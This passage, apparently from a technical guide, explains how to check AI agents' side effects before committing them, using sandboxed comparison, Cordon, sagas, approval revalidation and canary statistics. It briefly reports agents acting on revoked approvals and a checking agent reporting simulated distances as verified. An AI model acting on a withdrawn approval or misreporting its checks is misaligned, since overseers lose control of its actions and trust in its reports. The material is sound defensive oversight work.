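Builders can avoid writing stand-ins for tools by having a language model generate the replies. ToolEmu did this in 2023 to search for risky agent behaviour. If the agent asks to delete a file, for example, a second model writes the reply a file system might give. Later simulators learn from real traffic. *ParaAgent* (2026) trained one on 241,949 recorded request-response pairs. Ordinary code rejects malformed requests, the model answers the valid ones, and a cache stores the answers for reuse. Reusing answers saves money in training, but it can also repeat an invented answer many times.

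Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how often such simulations are right. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and ran the real code to record each reply and each change in the stored data. They then gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the state before each call, the call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and the changes.

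When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the final state correctly at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they were right in only 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% if they could reason before answering. In a larger set with 100 calls at each level, accuracy was 53% to 81% for calls that made one change, 22% to 39% for two changes and 1% to 6% for five.

The models predicted replies much more accurately than states, which makes the errors hard to spot. For four of the models, between 50% and 64% of the wrong state predictions on calls with three or more changes came with a reply that matched the real one exactly. Neither an agent nor a person reading its log would have seen any sign of the error. Liu and colleagues also found that the models tended to leave out side effects of the main action. The notification that the database trigger added for invoice 4711 is such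 a side effect, so a simulated first run could easily have missed it.

Models also invented rules, so a simulator can produce false alarms as well as false reassurance. In one case the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations, and three of the models rejected them for an "invalid latitude", although the latitudes were ordinary, such as 38.75.

The test was strict because it counted a prediction as wrong if a single value differed, and some values, such as the time on the computer's clock, are impossible to predict. But it also made the task easier by showing the models the tool's code. A builder who has the code can usually run it on copied data and get the right answer. Simulation is most tempting for outside services whose code is secret, and there the model has less information. Newer models may do better than these seven, but a builder should check their predictions against recorded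 calls before relying on them.

Simulated tools are more useful for improving a plan. In *Gecko* (2026), a model tries sequences of tool calls on simulated tools, receives feedback and revises them until one appears to work. A second agent then carries out the task with the real tools, using that sequence as a guide. This can correct a wrong argument or add a missing step before any real tool is called. But the second agent can depart from the plan, and the real tools may respond differently, so its calls still need a first run on copied data or a hold before they take effect.

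## Deciding whether to commit a sandboxed result

Zhang and colleagues planted a refund mistake to test EffectMatch, the program that caught the stray notification for invoice 4711. In the test, a customer asks a shop to cancel the unshipped items in order ORD-7281. The phone has arrived, but its case, priced at 35, has not shipped. The cancellation runs on a private copy of the shop's data and no tool call returns an error, but the copy shows a refund of 36. Only someone who already knows that the refund should be 35 can tell that the result is wrong.

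A request may not contain enough information to judge it before it runs. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of tasks that looked identical to a reviewer beforehand, though one task in each pair would leave a hidden extra change. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reviewed the 38 requests, approving 8, refusing 6 and referring 24 to a person. Approving 8 let 8 harmful runs through, and withholding approval from the other 30 also blocked 30 harmless ones. A smarter reviewer would face the same limit, because anyone who approves x of the harmless tasks can stop at most 38 − x of the harmful ones. Comparing the changes after the run distinguished the harmful task from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

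### Approved and observed outcomes

EffectMatch decides by comparing two lists. The approved outcome, A, contains every lasting change that the task's owner accepts from this particular run. The observed outcome, E, contains every lasting change that the run made. For invoice 4711, they are:

A = { invoice 4711 status: pending → paid }

E = { invoice 4711 status: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711 }

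Both lists keep count of repeats, so two identical notifications don't match a single one. If E is complete, the verdict is *exact* when E equals A and *diverged* when it differs, whether through an extra change, a missing change or a wrong value. If EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete, the verdict is *indeterminate*. For example, a payment whose confirmation never arrives is indeterminate, and EffectMatch doesn't start any dependent task until someone finds out whether the money moved.

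Someone must also choose how much detail the lists give about each change. For the invoice, EffectMatch only counted the writes to each table, which is enough to reveal an extra notification. Counting would not reveal a misspelt name in an import of 200 customers, because a correct import also adds 200 rows. For tasks like that, EffectMatch compares the values too.

### Rolling back invoice 4711

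EffectMatch holds the transaction open while it compares the changes, but databases can defer some triggers until commit, so the comparison would miss their writes. EffectMatch therefore makes these triggers run before the comparison, while it can still undo their writes.

E has one more entry than A, so the verdict is diverged. The rollback also removes the change to "paid", which the application did approve. Someone has to fix the trigger or approve the notification before trying again.

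The command returned a success message before the rollback, and another program might act on it. EffectMatch therefore saves its rejection in a permanent record that later steps must read first. In the test, two new processes started after the original one had exited, read the record, and did not run the dependent tasks.

If the lists had matched, EffectMatch would have issued a permit for that one transaction, checked again that the database's settings had not changed, and committed. The permit guards against a switch between the check and the commit. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having EffectMatch check an invoice file that read "paid", then substituting one that read "cancelled". EffectMatch refused the substitute in all 20 runs, but committed it in all 20 runs after they removed the link between the permit and the checked version.

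### Systems that can't hold a change

A database transaction is the best case, because EffectMatch can inspect a result and then make exactly that result permanent. Zhang and colleagues call systems that allow this "promotable". Other examples are file systems that can replace a whole file in one step and services that let a program save a draft and publish it later.

Many remote services act on a request as soon as it arrives. If EffectMatch has the only credentials for such a service, it can work as a gateway, an arrangement Zhang and colleagues call "mediated". EffectMatch writes the request itself from A, so the agent can't add an extra field. It also attaches an identifier so that the service can detect a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Afterwards, it reads back the affected records. The gateway stops unapproved requests, but it can detect an unapproved side effect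 inside the service only after it happens.

Services that offer neither drafts nor these controls are "opaque". EffectMatch can restrict what it sends them and examine any evidence they leave, but it can't undo anything. In a test where a remote service produced an extra effect, EffectMatch detected the divergence and stopped the next task in all 20 runs, but the extra effect remained each time.

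Reading records back also has limits. Zhang and colleagues edited issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track problems, and then reread five fields of each issue. When something else changed the title in the meantime, the check detected it in all 40 runs. But it could not identify who had made the change, and it would have missed any effect outside those five fields, such as an email to the issue's followers.

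### How well the comparison worked

Zhang and colleagues compared EffectMatch with a simpler safeguard, which also runs the task on a private copy but discards the copy only if a tool reports an error. They used 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. They wrote each task's approved outcome in advance, based on the request, the starting data and the business rules. They ran each task three times normally and three times with each of four faults. A broader test covered 206 tasks and two of the faults. Both methods saved the right result in all 36 normal runs of the 12 tasks.

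| Tasks | Fault | Runs that ended in a wrong state | Wrong results saved with the error check | Wrong results saved with EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Missing write | 36 of 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 12 | Repeated write | 9 of 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | Wrong value | 36 of 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 12 | Change to an extra field | 36 of 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 206 | Missing write | 354 of 618 | 138 | 0 |
| 206 | Repeated write | 138 of 618 | 138 | 0 |

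The faults in the 12 tasks produced 117 wrong results. EffectMatch rejected all of them, while the error check committed them all. In the normal runs of the 206 tasks, the error check also withheld 21 correct results because a tool call had failed, even though a later call had fixed the problem.

Inspecting a command's text can catch only problems that are visible in the text. On three database tasks, a rule that checked the text of each command stopped all nine unapproved writes that appeared in the command, but none of the 27 wrong results that came from triggers.

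EffectMatch's perfect scores owe a lot to the design of the tests, because Zhang and colleagues introduced every fault themselves. Once a program has a correct A and a complete E, finding a difference between them is easy, so the scores mainly show that EffectMatch collected the changes and acted on the verdict. When real agents attempted six of the tasks, all 108 runs reached the right state, so there were no faults for EffectMatch to catch. In three of the 54 runs that used it, a correct result wasn't saved at first because the agent finished without triggering the final check. Zhang and colleagues then made the check start automatically, and the three reruns succeeded.

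For the 206 tasks, A came from a saved successful run of the same task, but a company rarely has the correct result before the work is done. The 12 tasks are better evidence that somebody can write A in advance, although Zhang and colleagues picked requests that left no choices open. Most of the effort goes into writing A. Running the checks takes little time; verifying the database's settings, for instance, added about 15 milliseconds to an operation.

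### Who writes the approved outcome

As with invoice 4711, the task's owner supplies list A and the target system records list E. If the agent wrote A, any misunderstanding of the task would appear in both lists. For example, an agent that read "cancel what has not shipped" as "cancel the order" would list both items as cancelled, cancel both, and receive the verdict "exact". EffectMatch also checks that A comes from the designated source, because a forged list would match a forged result.

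Agents often miss their own errors even when they have the evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. No person has systematically checked Claude's reading, and almost none of the runs touched a shared system. The results are still a reason to keep the check separate from the agent and to give the checker direct access to the changed data instead of the agent's summary.

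Writing A by hand for every run would take too long, but many tasks follow a rule that a program can apply. For cancellations, Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule that selects the items not yet shipped, sets each refund to the price paid, keeps the original payment method and changes nothing else. A program applies the rule to each order's data to produce A. The company with 40,000 dormant accounts could write a rule that changes each account on the reviewed list from active to disabled, adds one email per owner to the queue and changes no other table. If disabling an account also deletes an invoice, the verdict is "diverged".

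Writing the rule can also expose a contradiction in the request. In one of the database tasks, the detailed instructions called for adding two employees and removing one, which would leave nine, but a final sentence gave the total as ten. Zhang and colleagues followed the detailed instructions. An agent might have followed either, so the task's owner should resolve such contradictions before the run.

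When an agent repairs a program, nobody can list in advance every line it will change. Checks on tasks like this have to rely on general limits, such as which folders may change and what information may leave the company.

### Checking a whole task with Cordon

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, applies general limits of this kind to everything an agent does during a task. It puts file changes into a shadow copy, and the agent continues as if they had taken effect. It holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. At the end, Cordon checks the file changes, the messages and the links between them together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards both.

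The links matter when the agent diagnosing an outage sends staff a chat message based on a log that contains an API key. Cordon records the chain from log to summary to message. A filter that scans the message will miss the key if the summary has encoded or reworded it. Cordon traces the message back to the log and blocks it unless the channel has permission to receive material from that log.

A check based on origin would also stop a summary with nothing secret in it, because the summary has the same chain of origin. A person then has to read the message and approve it. Cordon limits such an approval to one action, one destination and a set period, so approving one message doesn't let others through.

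Cordon also checks the combined size of the changes, because a cleanup command may stay inside its permitted folder and still delete far too many files. The deletions are held in the shadow copy, so Cordon can count them and abandon the task if the number exceeds a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent committed a harmful effect in all 45, and Cordon stopped every one before commit. For comparison, the team wrote adapters modelled on nine kinds of existing defence, including prompt guards, sandbox policies and output filters. The adapters stopped 14 workflows, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the harm.

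These results favour Cordon in several ways. Chen and colleagues built the workflows, the adapters and Cordon, and they chose risks that a whole-task check should find. They tested each adapter on only five workflows, so the total of 14 doesn't show what several defences would achieve if used together, as companies normally use them. And because every workflow was risky, the test couldn't reveal false alarms. On parts of two benchmarks with ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90% against 87.5% on one, 100% for both on the other). That suggests Cordon seldom prevents normal work, but it doesn't show how often a person would have to approve something harmless.

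A rejected task must also leave nothing behind. In all 15 trials with deliberately failed tasks, Cordon restored the workspace well enough for work to resume. Git's ordinary reset left a median of 73 differences and failed every trial. Adding Git's cleanup command let it pass 12, and it failed the other three because Git did not restore file permissions that the task had changed. *Janus* (2026), which compares several such systems, points out that Cordon's evidence comes from a rollback followed by a check that work can resume. A crash in the middle of a commit would be a harder test.

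Cordon protects only against effects that pass through it. It blocks a plugin whose effects it can't observe, or records that the plugin has acted outside Cordon's control. The outbox also works only if the agent can finish without a reply. If the agent must ask the staff a question before repairing the server, the outbox can't hold that question until the repair is complete. The task has to stop there, and the question needs its own check before it goes out.

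### Effects that can't be held back

If the system crashes while emptying the outbox, it may be unclear whether an approved message was sent. Cordon resends such a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error reply isn't enough, because the remote service may have acted before the error occurred. Keeping a careful record of the request doesn't help either if the service can't recognise duplicates. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) warns that an outbox can't guarantee that an effect happens exactly once across different services.

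Agents make repeated requests harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request again for each retry, so its content may differ and an identifier calculated from the original may no longer match. The software around the agent should therefore store the original request and resend it.

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to handle irreversible effects. It proposed letting the agent act first and having people judge the result, which is often easier than judging the code that produced it. This requires a way to undo the action. Where none exists, GoEx relies on "damage confinement", which limits in advance the harm the agent can do to what the user can tolerate. For example, a user might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but not give an agent access to their bank account.

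For databases, GoEx could either hold a transaction open until the user decided, much as EffectMatch does, or commit immediately and ask a language model for a command to reverse the change. The second method lets other people keep using the database, but the reversal may be wrong. GoEx tested reversals on a small database that the model had also written, so a reversal could pass the test and fail on the real data. For web services, it kept a list of reversals that had worked. Patil and colleagues described the idea as "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once", but this does not protect the user if the one mistake is a large payment.

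Some later systems undo actions using a saga, a pattern Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps that commit one at a time and pairs each with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then finds the conference full, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions while planning the job and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions. *POLAR*'s own system works out the recovery steps before the action runs, so a reviewer can see them in advance.

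Compensation is weaker than rollback because it doesn't erase the original event. A hotel may refuse the cancellation or keep a fee. A customer refunded for a wrong charge may already have paid the bank for an overdraft. The compensating action may also need permissions that the agent doesn't have. For these reasons, two of the designs *Janus* compares treat a compensation as a new action that must pass the same checks as any other. Another, Atomix, compensates the steps it can and holds irreversible effects until the final commit. That order makes sense for most jobs, because an agent that sends the confirmation email last has no email to retract if an earlier step fails.

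### Approvals that go stale

The live system keeps changing while a reviewer examines the result of a trial. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. While a person reviews one agent's request to transfer 1 credit, another agent transfers 1 credit from a different account belonging to the team. The reviewer then approves the first request, which was within the limit when it arrived, and the team's spending reaches 11 credits. The database reports no conflict because the transfers come from different accounts.

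The system can check the budget again when the approval arrives, or it can reserve the credit when the review begins. Rechecking may waste the reviewer's time, while a reservation ties up a credit that the team may never use. Peng and Wu also consider locking everything during the review, which would prevent the error but make unrelated work wait. Whichever method is used, the system must prevent other changes between the final check and the write. Otherwise, two requests can both pass the check before either updates the budget.

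*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reproduces a similar error with live models. One agent session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. Another session then got approval for its own change and saved a newer version. When the queued change was approved, the software rechecked the requester, the file's path, the type of operation and the permissions, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer text. This single run shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

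A company can avoid this error by recording the version of each item when it makes the sandbox copy. If invoice 4711 was at version 12 when it was copied, the live command should mark it as paid only if it is still at version 12. The database can check the version and write the change in one indivisible step. If someone has edited the invoice in the meantime, the command changes nothing and the trial has to run again.

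Version checks don't cover every case, because someone can withdraw an approval without changing the data. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes the release's only approval. The files and destination haven't changed, so a version check passes. Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent executed. In the other 5, the approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

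Telling an agent when an approval is valid does not reliably stop it from acting on an invalid one. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated when an approval was valid, then changed the approval or the facts behind it. Without a notice of the change, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the current status. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these errors for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

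A check in the receiving system worked better. In coding tasks, agents tried to publish 12 changes after losing approval for the live site. A service that checked only the version accepted all 12, and one that also checked the approval accepted none. A refusal at the last moment can still leave the agent with something useful to do. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, the agent published to a staging site instead, which the instructions named as an authorised fallback.

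The final check can also be too strict. An early version of the system in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) required an approval to keep the same internal identifier. But the approving service could reissue an equivalent approval under a new identifier, so the developers changed the check to compare who may do what, and under which policy. Similarly, the check should cover only the facts the decision depended on, because if any change to a busy database cancelled an approval, hardly any approval would last long enough to use.

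Before closing any of the 40,000 dormant accounts, the company needs to check that the account is still unused. If a customer logs in during the review, that account should come off the list, but the approval for the others remains valid. If the company closes a few hundred accounts first and waits for complaints, it needs to repeat this check before each later batch, because more customers may have returned by then.

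## Running a canary on part of the live system

Before closing the first 400 accounts, the company with 40,000 dormant accounts should decide which results would make it stop. Three complaints might be a good reason to halt the other 39,600 closures, or they might be normal after any email to 400 people. A manager who sets the limit after reading the complaints can too easily set it just above the number received.

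The company should therefore work in this order, with the first five steps complete before any account closes:

1. Pick the slice: 400 accounts at random.
2. Pick the control group: the dormant accounts that stay open for now.
3. Choose a few metrics: wrong closures, requests for help and bounced emails.
4. Set the observation window: 30 days, well within the 90 days in which the company can restore an account.
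5. Fix the pass rule: no wrong closures, and at most ten more requests for help than the control group's rate would predict.
6. Compare the slice with the control group.
7. Widen the slice to a few thousand accounts, or roll back by reactivating the 400.

### The slice and its control group

A canary often receives between 1% and 5% of a service's traffic, according to arc42, which publishes guidance on software architecture. That traffic should resemble the rest. A company that started with its oldest accounts would miss a fault that affects only newer kinds of subscription. Each customer should also stay on one version for the whole trial, because switching versions partway through a job may produce inconsistent answers. But tasks from the same customer tend to be alike, so fifty tasks from one customer are a weaker test than one task from each of fifty customers.

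Every log record should show which version handled the request. Google's faulty release raised failures across the whole service by one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad hour. When engineers plot the two versions separately, the failure rate is 20% for the faulty release and near zero for the other version. For an agent, the log of each task should therefore include the model, the prompt and the set of tools.

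*Best practices for configuring canary*, from the documentation of the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends comparing the canary with a second set of new servers running the old version, rather than with everything that has not received the change. Both sets should start at the same time and receive the same amount of traffic. A server that has just started is often slow until it has filled its cache, a store of recent answers, so a new version can look worse than old servers that have run for weeks. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks has a similar warm-up period, so if the new version starts with empty notes, its control group should too.

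Some teams do without a control group, switching everything to the new version and comparing its results with last week's. Google warns against this because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for example, the team would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

With agents, the model can also change in the meantime. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, imagines a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right team on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier has updated the model without notice. If the company had also rewritten the prompt on Tuesday, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the new prompt caused the drop. A control group still using the old prompt would get worse too, which would suggest that the model was the cause.

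Comparison with a control group can also mislead if both versions use the same database. Suppose a new version of a refund agent records prices in cents, while the old version expects euros. The old version reads 35 euros as 3,500 euros and refunds a hundred times too much. Failures rise in both groups, so the comparison may show little difference. Google recommends also checking absolute limits, such as a maximum failure rate for the whole service.

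Engineers can roll all traffic back to the old version within seconds, but the wrong prices stay in the database. Before the canary starts, they should check that the old version can read everything the new one writes. Labeling each record with the version that wrote it also helps people find the bad ones later.

### Metrics and the observation window

Google suggests ranking the possible metrics by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, then using no more than about a dozen. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices for a website. Processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting anybody, and engineers who get many false alarms start to ignore the canary. Failed requests can also cause false alarms, because "page not found" errors can rise when somebody shares a broken link.

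Each extra metric also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a harmless change has a 5% chance of failing each of 12 independent checks, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). Lowering the chance to about 0.4% per check brings the overall chance back to 5%, but then each check needs more data to detect a real fault. The overall chance of a false alarm is lower if the metrics rise and fall together.

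A small first stage should use blunt metrics, such as crashes and failed tasks, because only large effects show up in a few results. Suppose an agent normally fails 1% of its tasks and the canary handles 25 tasks on its first day. If the rule is to stop at three failures, a version that still fails 1% has about a 0.2% chance of triggering it, while a version that fails 20% has a 90% chance. A version that fails 1.5% will almost certainly get through. Engineers can look for changes that small in later, larger stages.

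The observation window has to cover at least one complete job. If some of an agent's tasks take six hours, a canary with a two-hour window could pass before any of them has finished. In systems that pass a job from one worker to another, Google advises keeping the whole job with either the canary's workers or the control group's, so that the results don't mix.

Some faults also appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight may miss them. A canary can also give the wrong result if its metrics cover a longer period than it does. Google describes a 30-minute canary that engineers judge by errors per hour. If an unrelated problem caused errors just before the canary began, those errors still count, and a good release fails.

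Long canary windows delay other work. Google strongly recommends running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. A team that releases software every day therefore can't watch each release for a week.

### Google's Canary Analysis Service

Google automated the comparison with a central program, the Canary Analysis Service. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) report in *Canary Analysis Service* that the program evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The service only observes, while a separate rollout tool applies the change to part of a system, sends the service a list of canary and control machines with the times to compare, and acts on the verdict.

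One request can contain several pairs of groups. For example, a new version of a website might work well itself but send slow queries to the database servers behind it. Engineers can compare the new version with the old one, and also compare the database servers that each uses.

For each pair, the service runs a set of checks. Each check uses a statistical test to compare one metric, such as the crash rate, between the canary and the control group. If any check fails in any pair, the whole evaluation fails. The service sends the rollout tool "pass" or "fail", or "none" if it could not determine a result. It does not send a probability, because Davidovič and Beyer did not want every rollout tool to need its own rule for interpreting one. The service needs at least five minutes of data.

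Most engineers don't know which statistical test suits their program, so the service can learn from past changes. It records how often each check has failed for that program and ignores a failure if that check usually fails during ordinary releases.

This creates a risk when engineers retry a failed release. Suppose a new version uses too much memory. The memory check fails, the engineer assumes it is a false alarm, and the rollout tool tries again. Each attempt adds another failure to the history, until the service treats the failure as normal and lets the release through. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge the problem but expect it to shrink as engineers come to trust the verdicts and investigate failures. That is less reassuring if the releases are managed by an agent, which can retry many times in one night. A safer rule would keep repeated attempts at the same version out of the history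 until a person has explained the first failure.

### Spinnaker's score

Spinnaker gives a canary a score instead of failing it on any single check. Its analysis tool, Kayenta, came from Google and Netflix, and Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* lists three possible results: success, marginal and failure.

According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta tests whether each metric differs significantly between the canary and the control group, and labels it "Pass", "High" or "Low". The score is the percentage of metrics that pass, so 9 out of 10 gives a score of 90.

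As a starting point, Spinnaker's developers suggest three runs of one hour each. The canary fails immediately if any run scores below 75, and the last run must score at least 95. Scores of 100, 90 and 100 would therefore pass, while 100, 100 and 90 would fail. The developers stress that each team should adjust these numbers to its own system.

The score can hide a serious problem. If a canary has 20 metrics in one group and 19 of them pass, it scores exactly 95 and succeeds, even if the failed metric is the error rate. Engineers can prevent this by marking the error rate as critical, which reduces the whole score to zero if that metric fails.

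In Spinnaker, a metric with no data doesn't automatically fail the canary, because an error counter may be empty when there have been no errors. But the counter is also empty if the canary never received any work, so the pass rule should require a minimum number of completed tasks. arc42 also suggests releasing a deliberately faulty version, for example one with 5% errors, to confirm that the analysis rolls it back at the first stage.

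These tools work best with a steady flow of data. Spinnaker's developers recommend at least 50 measurements of each metric per run. A server that reports every minute produces that many in less than an hour, but an agent whose canary handles 25 tasks a day would need two days to finish 50 tasks.

### What a trial of 400 accounts can find

Suppose the agent would wrongly close 1 account in 1,000, or about 40 of the 40,000. The chance that all 400 closures in the slice are correct is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%, so the trial has only a 33% chance of including at least one mistake. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have to close about 3,000 accounts in the trial.

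A trial without mistakes is also consistent with a higher error rate than this. If the true rate were 0.75%, a slice of 400 would still have a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.75%, so there could still be up to about 300 wrong closures among the 40,000. For a trial without mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit (3/400 = 0.75%).

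Both calculations assume that the company notices every mistake. If only one in five owners affected by a mistake complains before the window ends, the chance of hearing about a 1-in-1,000 fault falls from 33% to about 8%.

| Accounts in the slice | Chance of at least one wrong closure | Chance of at least one complaint | Highest likely error rate if nobody finds a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33% | 8% | 0.75% |
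| 1,000 | 63% | 18% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 45% | 0.10% |

The two middle columns assume that the agent wrongly closes 1 account in 1,000. The last column gives the 95% confidence limit and assumes that somebody checks every closure. If the company relies on complaints instead, and only one wronged owner in five complains, the limit is five times as high. With 400 accounts and no complaints, the error rate could then be as high as 3.7%, or nearly 1,500 of the 40,000 accounts.

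The company can improve its chances of discovering the fault without closing more accounts by looking for mistakes itself. Staff could phone all 400 owners, or check whether each account holds stored files. They could also count attempts to log in to disabled accounts, because an owner who tries and gives up may never complain. If staff found every mistake this way, the chance would return to 33%. The company could then close about 3,000 more accounts as a second stage before closing the rest.

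### Comparing two failure rates

A single wrong closure is enough to stop the account job. But most agents fail some tasks even when nothing new is wrong, so the company has to determine whether the canary fails more often than the control group. Detecting a small difference takes a surprisingly large number of tasks.

Suppose the old version fails 1% of tasks and the company wants to know if the new one fails 1.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). With two groups of equal size, the number of tasks in each is approximately:

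n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance (counting differences in either direction) and 80% power. With failure rates p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.015, the formula gives about 7,700 tasks per group. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a larger increase takes far fewer tasks. A rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 per group.

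If the canary receives 5% of the tasks and the control group gets the other 95%, the canary needs only about 4,800 tasks, because the control group is large enough to give a precise estimate of the old failure rate. But if the agent does 500 tasks a day, the canary would get only 25 of them, so the trial would take 192 days, more than six months. With a control group the same size as the canary, it would take about ten months.

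A larger slice shortens the trial considerably:

| Share of tasks in the canary | Canary tasks needed | Days at 500 tasks a day | Extra failures if the fault is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,800 | 192 | 24 |
| 20% | 5,400 | 54 | 27 |
| 50% | 7,700 | 31 | 39 |

The last column shows the additional failures customers would suffer during the whole trial. It rises from 24 to only 39 when the canary grows from 5% to 50%, because the trial ends so much sooner. For small faults, a large canary therefore does less harm than its size suggests. A 50% canary is a bad first stage, though, because a severe fault would affect half of all customers on the first day. A small stage with blunt metrics should come before it.

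### Paired tests and individual review

Engineers also need fewer tasks if they give both versions the same ones. Otherwise, one version may happen to get harder tasks and look worse because of it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test counts only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. Suppose both versions attempt 1,000 tasks and disagree on 20, with the new version failing 15 that the old one completed and completing 5 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the new version would do worse on 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. If both versions also failed another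 15 tasks, the totals would be 30 failures against 20. An engineer who compared only those totals would calculate about an 8% chance of the new version doing at least that much worse if the two were equally good, and might let it through.

A paired test needs fewer tasks when the versions disagree less often. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, it needs about 3,100 tasks if the versions disagree on 1% of them. If the versions fail independently, they will disagree on about 2.5%, and the test needs the same 7,700 tasks as before. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of the same model, which tend to fail on the same questions, and their method could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points. An agent with a different model may share fewer failures with the old version, so the test may need more tasks.

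Agents can also fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but every repeat costs money.

Paired tests can't use live actions, because two versions can't both pay the same invoice. One or both must work in a sandbox, or the new version can do a shadow run. In a shadow run, it works on copies of real requests and the company discards its outputs. Google warns that a shadow run can still affect the live system if the two share resources. For example, if both versions use the same cache, one may find answers the other has stored and appear faster than it is.

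With only 25 canary tasks a day, a person can review every one. The reviewer can check the effects of each task against its approved outcome and find mistakes that no metric counts. Some mistakes are serious enough that a single case should end the canary. If the new version sends one customer's file to another, the company should stop the canary immediately, even if the new version's overall failure rate is lower than the old version's.

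### Checking before the trial ends

Engineers may want to check a canary's results repeatedly to catch faults early, but an ordinary significance test keeps its 5% false alarm rate only if they run it once, at a time they chose beforehand. The measured difference between two equally good versions drifts up and down as results arrive, so each extra check is another chance to see it at an unusually high point. If engineers stop the test there, they won't see the difference shrink again. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

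Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, found that continuous checking more than doubled the error rate by 10,000 observations. In theory, someone who keeps checking forever will eventually get a false alarm. Checking less often helps only a little. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with a check after every ten respondents, and the false alarm rate was still far above 5%.

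Netflix had this problem with its canaries because developers kept rerunning tests that were valid only if run once. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 canaries with no fault and checked each after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One ordinary test raised false alarms in 57 of the simulations, and another did so in 64. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, raised none.

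Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each check, so that the chance of a false alarm across all checks stays below 5%. One important metric at Netflix is the delay between a viewer pressing play and the film starting. With 1,000 observations, an ordinary test can estimate the share of viewers who wait less than any given time to within 4.3 percentage points. Lindon and colleagues' sequential method has a margin of 8.7 points, and reducing it to 4.3 would take about four times as much data. But with this method, engineers can check the results after every observation and stop as soon as the ranges for the two versions no longer overlap.

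The Netflix test compares the whole range of delays because an average can hide a fault. If most films start slightly faster but a few take much longer, the average may stay the same while viewers with slow connections give up.

In one real canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing films, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that a streaming canary can finish even sooner if the analysis adjusts for known differences between devices. But these fast results depend on a huge number of viewers. A canary that gives an agent 25 tasks a day would still need months to reveal a half-point rise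 in failures.

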